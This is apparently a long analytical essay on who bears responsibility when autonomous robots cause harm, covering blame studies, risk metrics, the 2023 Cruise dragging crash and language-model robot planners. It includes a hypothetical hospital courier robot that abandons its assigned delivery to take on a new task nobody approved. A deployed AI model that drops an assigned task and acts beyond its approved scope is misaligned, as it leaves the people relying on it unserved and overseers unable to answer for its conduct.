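### Tracking and tracing

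Meaningful human control requires that a machine's behaviour respond to human reasons and that we can trace it to a person who understands it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt these two conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, so that engineers and institutions can design for them.

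The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It was tracking the background instead of the animal, and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

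The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably react to them, for instance with anger, because of what the system does. This person need not be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

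Applied to the three couriers, the conditions give different results.

The fixed-route courier responds to almost nothing except an obstacle in its way. If a linen trolley blocks the corridor, the robot stops, even when a patient on Ward 6 needs a drug within ten minutes. But tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including people and buildings, so the hospital can satisfy it by using the robot only for routine deliveries and having staff carry anything urgent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a similar remedy, separate lanes, for driverless cars that can't cope with cyclists. Tracing is easy here because the technician who drew the route and the manager who approved it can both know where the robot will go.

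With the rerouting courier, tracking depends on what its risk map measures. Suppose the map rates a corridor as safe because few people use it, but those few are frail patients coming out of a side door. The robot would behave the same way if they were athletic young porters, so it isn't tracking the reason that matters. It makes the same kind of mistake as the wolf detector. Tracing succeeds if the engineer who set the weight for risk understands its effect on the route and realises that an injured patient could fairly complain to her. If she has left the company and the hospital considers the weight a factory setting, perhaps nobody meets the condition.

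The task-changing courier might do better on tracking than the other two, because it responds to a patient who is bleeding heavily, while they would carry on to Ward 6. But to pass, it must also respond to the needs of the patient it leaves waiting, and a message from the theatre contains no information about those needs. It has more trouble with tracing, because nobody approved the new destination. Nobody has to approve each trip, but someone has to know that the robot can abandon a delivery and accept that they will answer for it.

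Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training, so nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use. The same could happen at the hospital if the engineers knew that the courier might drop deliveries and expected staff to watch for it, while the staff believed that it always completed them. An hour of training could teach the staff that the courier might drop deliveries and that they are expected to watch for this.

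Satisfying both conditions doesn't make a system good. If a commander wants a military advantage and deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, she has meaningful control over it and is guilty.

A defender of the gap can accept all of this and still object that understanding a robot in general is different from foreseeing a particular harm. The engineer may know that a learning courier will sometimes surprise her, but not when or how. The conditions also leave a lot to judgement, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. People have to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably a robot must respond to them, so two hospitals could disagree about whether the same courier passes. The conditions are more useful for preventing gaps than for proving that none exist.

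### The choice to deploy

A third group of replies holds people responsible for a robot's harm because they chose to use it. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire can't know where every shell will land, but she accepted the risk, so she is responsible for the ones that go astray. Sparrow reports that the armed forces that wanted to deploy autonomous weapons preferred this approach. Nyholm makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner can't predict what it will do, but that hardly excuses switching it on.

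This reply challenges the first premise of the gap argument, because a person can control a risk without controlling each outcome. Matthias objects that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

Statistics can make harm foreseeable. Suppose a hospital's courier robots make 200 trips a day and one trip in 100,000 injures somebody. The managers can't know which trip it will be, but they can expect about one injury every 500 days. If they could cheaply have halved that rate and chose not to, we can blame them for that choice even though they didn't choose the victim. If they took every reasonable precaution and the service was worth the remaining risk, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the managers would still owe the injured person an explanation.

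Sparrow replies that the artillery comparison treats a machine that picks its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. Armies want such weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than shells. They differ from shells because they choose their own targets, and the officer doesn't make that choice. If we hold her responsible anyway, we risk punishing her for something she couldn't control. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a kind of weapon that makes this the normal result.

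The officer may also be unable to judge the risk. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that autonomous weapons can stay under sufficient control if commanders follow a proper procedure for selecting targets, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law, its resistance to hacking and the training of its operators. They doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it. That is a good objection to relying on the procedure, but it doesn't excuse whoever decided to issue a weapon that its users couldn't assess.

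In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but say that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what the robots do. A hospital's chief executive could make a similar promise about its courier robots. There would then be someone to explain an accident and bear its consequences. It is less clear whether she would deserve blame, because volunteering to take the blame for something doesn't usually make a person guilty of it.

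The argument that managers are responsible because they deployed the robot works best for familiar harms, such as collisions. It is harder to apply if a hospital's managers never imagined that a courier robot could abandon a delivery of antibiotics. We would then have to ask whether they should have imagined it, which is an ordinary question about negligence, though not always an easy one. After the first abandoned delivery, they could foresee another, so they would no longer have that excuse.

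### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns of nearly the opposite danger, that blame will fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

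*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the fatal Uber crash of 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver even though the car's software had also failed to identify the victim. It also discusses the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and quotes Elish's explanation of why blame falls on pilots: nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so human error was the only kind left to find.

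Something similar could happen at the hospital. Say the courier's specification allows it to change its destination and requires a nurse to monitor the fleet. When the antibiotics arrive late, the robot has met the specification and the nurse hasn't done what it requires of her, though she was monitoring twelve robots while looking after patients. An inquiry that only compares what each party did with its written duties will blame her.

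Sparrow raises a related worry about fighter pilots. An AI system may sort the radar data and show the pilot icons for friends and enemies, leaving the pilot to decide only whether to fire. If an icon is wrong, the pilot made the final decision but relied on the software to tell friends from enemies.

An accident can involve both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone, because the nurse may get the blame when nobody deserves it. The responsibility gap may even encourage the crumple zone, since the nearest operator is an easy substitute when people can't find anyone who deserves punishment. Nyholm describes John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a robot's harm but can find no suitable target.

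### Whom people blame in experiments

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, observe that philosophers find it absurd to blame robots, yet studies suggest that people sometimes do. People have blamed real robots as well as imaginary ones. The University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, wrongly scored a scavenger hunt and denied participants a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and 65 per cent said afterwards that it was at least partly to blame.

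Researchers have long suspected that a robot's autonomy affects how much people blame it. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, examined the effects of autonomy and transparency. In a later experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, 164 people read about teams of humans and robots whose tasks had gone wrong, then divided the blame between the human, the robot and the surroundings. They blamed robots described as non-autonomous almost as little as the surroundings, and robots described as autonomous almost as much as the human. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, says that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, but the abstract it reproduces doesn't support that stronger claim.

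*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a newer experiment on legal decisions, found a steadier shift in perceived responsibility from the human to the AI. It randomly assigned 300 people to scenarios in which an AI had a small, moderate or large role. As the AI's role grew, their average rating of the human's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

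Blame depends on the specific action as well as the general level of autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a story about hacking. When the AI had a medium level of agency, participants blamed whichever one did the hacking more.

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver share a car and both make mistakes, people blame the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because comparing two drivers in the same car is different from judging an automated driver alone. Awad's result could mean that people treat the human driver as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for failures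 they had little control over, or that people think the human should have known better.

People can hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human works with an AI, even if nothing suggests that the human was at fault. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, who read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with a loan, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Participants rated the first human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that human.

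Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague. This fits Furlough's finding that people blame a robot less when they think it has little autonomy. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister their four studies, which involved office software rather than robots, but the effect appeared in all of them.

People who might end up in the crumple zone also seem willing to accept the blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The crew wouldn't have to touch the wheel or pedals. For an ordinary journey, 21 chose the crew, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For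 an emergency journey, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Those who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

This is a small sample from a single workplace, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The respondents may also have been thinking of their professional duties rather than of who could have prevented the crash. One said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on. That seems fair, since the crew might be treating a patient in the back at the time.

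Operators feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another.

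The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available until the final round. Narrowing the choice to two options didn't improve accuracy significantly. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether a human overseer is worth requiring if safety improves only when that person has nothing left to decide. It is less clear whether the number of options affected judgements of the AI's responsibility. The abstract says it didn't, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

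These experiments cannot establish who deserves blame. Even if most fire crews accepted responsibility for a crash they could not have prevented, it would be unfair to punish them. The experiments are better evidence of whom people are likely to blame, though even that depends on the answers participants can choose from. Furlough's participants could blame the human, the robot or the surroundings, but not the manufacturer or the employer. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi combined the driving system and its manufacturer into one answer, so we can't tell how many of the eight people who chose it meant the manufacturer.

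When people blame a machine, they may blame its maker less. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study in which an AI did something wrong, such as attaching racist labels to photos. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed the AI more when they thought it had a humanlike mind, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less to the company.

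## Does weighing risk during a task amount to deciding?

How much blame a robot's maker deserves depends partly on how much of the robot's choice the maker had already made. When a robot weighs risk during a task, it estimates the danger and follows a rule that turns the estimate into an action. People write that rule, often long before the task begins, but the robot makes the estimate and usually acts on it before anyone could check it.

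### Monitoring the plan

The simplest way for a robot to detect trouble is execution monitoring, which links each See-Think-Act cycle to the next by comparing results with expectations. Suppose the courier robot's wheels have turned far enough to carry it ten metres, but its laser scanner shows that it has moved only six. Its engineers expected some slipping and set a tolerance of 20 per cent. The shortfall is 40 per cent, so the robot stops. This kind of monitor is simple and fairly dependable because it doesn't have to identify the cause, such as a wet floor or a bed in the way. Somebody still has to choose a tolerance loose enough to let the robot cross a doormat but tight enough to stop it when it is pushing against a bed.

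A monitor reacts to trouble that has already begun. To choose between two routes, a robot has to compare failures that haven't happened yet.

### Five ways to compare two routes

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) define a "risk metric" as a rule that turns a range of possible costs into a single number. They point out that any system that assigns costs to outcomes has to use one.

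Suppose a robot can choose route A, which takes 60 seconds and has a 2 per cent chance of getting it stuck, or route B, which takes 200 seconds and has a 0.1 per cent chance. If it gets stuck, it has to wait another 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for someone to free it.

The most common metric is the expected cost, the average over many trips. It is 60 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 260 seconds for route A and 200 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 210 seconds for route B, so the robot takes B.

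An average can hide a rare disaster. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car, on average, doesn't crash. An engineer worried about this can add a chance constraint, an upper limit on the probability of failure. The robot then takes the fastest route within the limit. A limit of 5 per cent allows both routes, so the robot takes A, the faster one, but a limit of 1 per cent allows only B.

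Chance constraints suit events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but they do not account for how bad the failure is. A route with a 2 per cent chance of a scratched bumper and one with a 2 per cent chance of a fall down the stairs both meet a 5 per cent limit.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the worst few per cent of outcomes. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips on route A. In the worst 50, it gets stuck on 20 trips, which take 10,060 seconds each, and completes the other 30 in the usual 60 seconds, so the average is 4,060 seconds. On route B, the worst 50 trips include one on which the robot gets stuck and 49 ordinary ones, and the average is 400 seconds. The robot chooses B because this average is much lower.

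The most extreme metric considers only the worst possible outcome, which usually makes a robot too cautious. As Majumdar and Pavone put it, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Here, however, the metric makes the robot take the riskier route. The robot could get stuck on either one, and the worst case is 10,060 seconds on A and 10,200 on B, so it chooses A, where it is twenty times more likely to get stuck.

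The last column of this table shows how far the choice also depends on the robot's estimate of the risk on route A, if everything else stays the same:

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice | Estimated risk at which the robot would take A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 260 s | 210 s | B | Below 1.5% |
| Fastest route within a 5% failure limit | 60 s | 200 s | A | Up to 5% |
| Fastest route within a 1% failure limit | Ruled out | 200 s | B | Up to 1% |
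| Lowest average of the worst 5% | 4,060 s | 400 s | B | Below 0.17% |
| Lowest worst case | 10,060 s | 10,200 s | A | Any |

With the same map, sensors and estimates, the robot takes A under two of these rules and B under the other three. The people who set the measure, the limit and the penalty for failure therefore settle much of the choice. If the hospital always kept a porter nearby who could free the robot in an hour and a half, the penalty for getting stuck would be 5,400 seconds. The expected times would then be 168 seconds for A and about 205 for B, so this staffing decision would make the robot switch to A.

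Some metrics that sound sensible can lead to absurd choices. Engineers often add the variance, a measure of how much the costs vary, to the expected cost. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs are more spread out, so it scores 3.75 against the second's 3.44. A robot that minimizes this metric would pick the second controller.

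Reassessing risk partway through a task can also produce contradictions. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot would reject a plan at the start because its CVaR is too high, even though the CVaR would be acceptable after the first step, whatever happened in that step. They recommend building up the assessment one step at a time to avoid this, but concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

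To explain what a sensible metric would look like, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's potential costs, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk. They think regulators might one day require approved metrics, so that individual engineers would no longer make this choice. There is a precedent in banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 so that banks would use CVaR to assess market risk.

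### Risk measures in the field

CVaR has helped a full-sized vehicle avoid obstacles that its designers hadn't prepared it for. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained software on about four hours of expert off-road driving. The software learned to score how strongly the vehicle should avoid each kind of ground from where the human drivers went, without anyone setting the scores by hand. For each 40-centimetre square, it predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single one.

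With CVaR switched on, the planner uses the average of the worst part of that range. This hardly changes how it treats squares where the software's predictions are certain, but makes it more likely to avoid squares where they are uncertain. In one case, a self-driving all-terrain vehicle came to some traffic cones on a trail, and its training data had contained no cones. Without CVaR, the software's predictions about the cones were too optimistic, and it planned a path straight through them. With CVaR, the vehicle left the trail and went around them through the grass.

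On a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, the version without CVaR had two collisions, while the version with it had none but needed a safety operator to step in once. The version with CVaR was also slightly slower, averaging 4.49 metres per second compared with 4.79. The counts are so small that they could differ on another day, but the cones show a plausible reason for the improvement.

The vehicle also adjusts how much risk it accepts. It accepts slightly less when it is going faster than a set speed and slightly more when it falls below another set speed, so it takes more risk when it is making little progress. Engineers wrote this rule, but nobody chooses the risk level at any given moment.

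In other systems, a person sets the level of risk. In *ProTrav* (2026), which researchers tried in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, a single coefficient controls how much uncertainty about the terrain raises the cost the planner assigns to it. At zero, the robot plans using only the average cost. At 0.842 it plans with 80 per cent confidence, and at 1.645 with 95 per cent.

### Backup controllers

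A robot's main controller may be too complex for engineers to prove safe. They can pair it with a simple backup controller whose behaviour they can verify. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe, and switches control to the backup before the robot reaches a state where it no longer could. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, or a Simplex architecture.

Suppose the courier is travelling at two metres per second and its backup controller only brakes, slowing the robot by one metre per second every second. The robot needs two metres to stop, so the monitor must hand control to the backup while at least two metres of clear floor remain to prevent a collision.

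The main controller can take any action within that boundary. The boundary lets engineers limit the robot's worst behaviour without approving, or even understanding, each of its choices.

The protection works only if the assumptions behind it hold. On a wet floor the courier might brake half as hard and need four metres to stop, so a boundary that engineers verified for dry floors would trigger the backup too late. The backup's response also has to suit the situation. Braking would be the wrong response to the oncoming stretchers in the simulated hospital corridor.

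### Robots that ask for help

A robot can ask a person what to do instead of falling back on a fixed response. It must then detect when it is too unsure to continue, which is difficult for robots that plan with language models because these models are often confident when they are wrong.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model suggests several possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. The scores are unreliable by themselves, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates from past examples how high a score must be for an option to stay in consideration.

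The researchers first collect examples, typically 400, and label the right answer in each. For a success rate of 85 per cent, the basic version of the method then sets a threshold that the right answer's score reaches in 341 of the 400 examples. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot goes ahead.

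A user who wants a 95 per cent success rate needs a threshold that the right answer reaches in 381 of the 400 examples. This threshold is usually lower, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. KnowNo can then guarantee the chosen success rate, even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate, as long as new tasks resemble the examples, the person answers correctly and the robot can physically carry out its plan.

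The last condition made a difference in Ren and colleagues' tests in an office kitchen. The robot had the right plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent, but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. Without any help it completed 51 per cent. The improvement took a lot of human effort, since the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. With a worse language model, tested without the physical robot, KnowNo still produced the right plan 87 per cent of the time, but it did so by raising the rate of requests to 86 per cent.

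Later systems apply the same method to other parts of a robot's work. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses it on a model that checks a robot's proposed actions, and *CPNav* (2026) uses it on the individual moves of a robot searching an unfamiliar building. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) shows that a version can run in real time on a small wheeled robot, using a computer that draws less than 30 watts. A person chooses the acceptable error rate, as with the failure limit for routes A and B.

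Robots already in service also ask for help, which can cause delays when many do so at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff for a "confirmation check" first. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests spiked and the backlog delayed some replies, which added to the congestion.

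Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. The company later began an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. IoT Insider reports that Waymo blamed processes it had designed early in its deployment.

Waymo doesn't say how its cars measure uncertainty. Whatever the method, an uncertainty threshold that works when cars request help from staff one at a time can fail when the same event leads hundreds to request it at once. Even a correct answer from staff is of limited use to a car that has already blocked a junction for several minutes.

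### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise crash

A driverless car that can't continue its trip needs to reach what SAE International's J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the situation, the car might stop in its lane or pull over.

The term "minimal risk" is too strong. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. GlobalAutoRegs lists a draft amendment of May 2026 to UN rules on automated driving that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a more modest term.

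On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road while manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, described the crash in a recall report to the US road safety regulator and commissioned investigations from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' findings into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

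The pedestrian had started to cross against the signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

The taxi had been speeding up towards the crossing because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. According to Exponent's analysis, the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It began to brake too late, hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and ran over her.

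The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, who was underneath the car. One of its cameras captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. The taxi also didn't need to pull over. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb but had misidentified its own location.

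The taxi dragged the pedestrian for about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Her body was resisting the car's movement and one of the car's wheels was spinning, so monitoring software detected too much slip and brought the car gradually to a halt. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres. Like the courier pushing against a bed, the taxi stopped because its movement didn't match its commands, without ever identifying what was in the way.

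Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the software chose this response. A collision detection subsystem was responsible for "electing a post-collision response", which in many cases meant pulling over and in others staying put. The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed. Engineers had written the possible responses and the method for choosing between them, but no person chose one that night.

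Cruise recalled the software on all 950 affected vehicles and said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven over five million miles when the crash happened, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39 per cent if they happen once every 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent if they happen once every 100 million. One crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the more pessimistic end of Cruise's range better.

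Koopman argues that the car should have had to wait for its remote staff before moving again. He suggests that Cruise's engineers may have wanted to avoid this because the company had faced heavy criticism for stalled taxis that blocked streets. If so, they weighed traffic jams against injuries when they designed the software, much as the engineer in the earlier example weighed delay against getting stuck.

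Cruise also explained the incident badly. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but Cruise didn't point it out in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. Cruise relied on a video to show what had happened, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the federal regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

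### The engineers' rule and the robot's estimate

The argument against saying that the Cruise taxi decided to pull over is that people had already made all the value judgements involved. Engineers chose what counted as a severe collision and what the car should do about it. Engineers likewise choose how much risk the robot may take when it picks between routes A and B. Once it has its estimates of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, picking a route takes only arithmetic. The recall fits this view, because Cruise's engineers edited the software to change how the car would respond to an identical crash. JPL's engineers did something similar when they raised AutoNav's slope limit.

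But the robot can't apply the rule without estimates, and no person told it that route A had a 2 per cent chance of getting it stuck. If it had estimated 1.4 per cent, it would have taken route A under the rule of lowest expected cost. We often say that people decide in cases like this. Suppose a hospital's guideline tells surgeons to operate if the chance of a rupture is above 5 per cent. A surgeon who examines a patient and puts the chance at 6 per cent has decided to operate, although she didn't write the guideline. Similarly, it may be reasonable for a car to pull over after a light side collision, but the pedestrian was dragged because the software judged that the car had been in that kind of collision.

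Unlike the taxi, the surgeon can notice that the guideline wasn't written for a patient like this one and refuse to follow it. The taxi could not check whether "side impact" was a good description of what had just happened, and people had designed its method of telling types of collision apart. Someone who thinks that deciding requires the ability to question a rule will conclude that the taxi decided nothing.

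But engineers who design a method don't decide every result it produces. Cruise's engineers had decided what the car should do after a side impact, but not that running over a pedestrian counted as one, and they would certainly have rejected that classification if they had seen it. The pullover can therefore reasonably be called an independent decision, at least about means, although the car didn't choose its own goal.

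The strength of this claim depends on how much the estimate affects the choice of route. With a 5 per cent failure limit, the robot takes route A whether it estimates the risk at 1 per cent or 4 per cent, so the limit largely determines the route. With the rule of lowest expected cost, a change from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent is enough to change the route. The claim's strength also depends on how much interpretation the estimate requires. HOSBOT's recharging rule requires very little, because it relies on a battery gauge. Working out what a car has just hit, from partly blocked sensors in under two seconds, is a much harder judgement.

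By this test, the same robot can decide very little on one trip and a lot on the next. The off-road vehicle that Triest and colleagues built is near the upper end of that range. It infers from examples of human driving how strongly to avoid different ground, and its risk level rises and falls as it drives, so an engineer could read every rule in its software and still not know which way it would go around the cones.

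Calling the pullover a decision doesn't move the blame to the car, because engineers can test how often their software misjudges a collision and choose what the car does when the software might be wrong. One of Cruise's remote staff later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. If the car had been designed to wait for that worker's answer before pulling over, it could have misjudged the impact in the same way without dragging her.

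## Does the distinction hold for robots run by learned models?

Cruise's engineers gave their taxis a list of possible responses to a collision. Many newer robots have no such list. Their developers train a neural network on examples of people doing a task, and the network produces the robot's movements. If one network selects the next step, estimates whether it is safe and moves the arm, it is hard to separate following a plan from deciding.

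Most of these robots use one of two designs. In one, a reasoning model writes the steps in words and a second model carries them out. In the other, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction in words straight to movement, with no separate plan to read. The designs overlap, because the second model in the first design is often a VLA that receives one step at a time.

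### SayCan

An early example of the first design is SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). Language models could already produce sensible instructions for a chore, but these ignored what a particular robot could do in a particular room. The researchers gave their robot a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, and a way to choose among them.

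SayCan scores every skill twice. A language model estimates how useful the skill would be as the next step, and another learned model estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete it. The robot multiplies the two scores and performs the skill with the highest product. It then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores the skills again, repeating until "done" gets the highest score.

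Suppose someone tells the robot they have spilled a drink. Picking up a sponge scores 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for feasibility, because there is no sponge within reach. Looking for a sponge scores 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for picking up a sponge and 0.27 for looking for one, so the robot looks for a sponge.

In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable sequence of steps for 84 per cent of its instructions and completed the sequence for 74 per cent. Comparing the two figures helps distinguish bad plans from good plans that the robot carried out badly.

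Planning and risk assessment are easy to tell apart in SayCan because each has its own number. The risk assessment is crude because, like a chance constraint, it doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. Carrying a pan of boiling water could score as well as carrying an empty one. People wrote the list of skills, but the robot chose to look for a sponge without being told to. SayCan was already making decisions in 2022 if choosing a subgoal can count as deciding.

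### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models divide the work in the same way, but without SayCan's scoring rule. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoid robots now have a reasoning model that plans the task and a VLA that turns the plan into low-level commands.

The reasoning models in the Gemini line are labelled ER, for "embodied reasoning". *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) reports that the model can search the web for information and call a VLA, or any other function a developer supplies, to do the physical work. The VLA released with it also writes text. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it "thinks before taking action and shows its process", so a robot using both models can produce a written plan for the task and more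 text before each movement. By July 2026, the second version of the reasoning model could plan tasks lasting several minutes and coordinate a team of robots, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

Version 2.5, a new VLA, came out in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google's most capable. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the success rate improved by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. This is hard to interpret without the starting rates, because an improvement of 100 per cent could mean going from 45 to 90 successes in a hundred, or from 5 to 10.

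The same report describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. The reasoning model kept track of the overall job while version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line.

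Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts. The figure could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts, which would be much weaker evidence than 960 in 1,000. The definition of a success also matters. If the robot placed each bracket correctly 96 per cent of the time, it would complete a kit of ten without an error only about two-thirds of the time.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of independence, because the robot chose only how to carry out a task that people had specified closely. The production line determined which bracket came next. The robot chose how to reach into a jumbled bin and which of several identical brackets to grasp, which are difficult choices for a machine.

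### SRT-H

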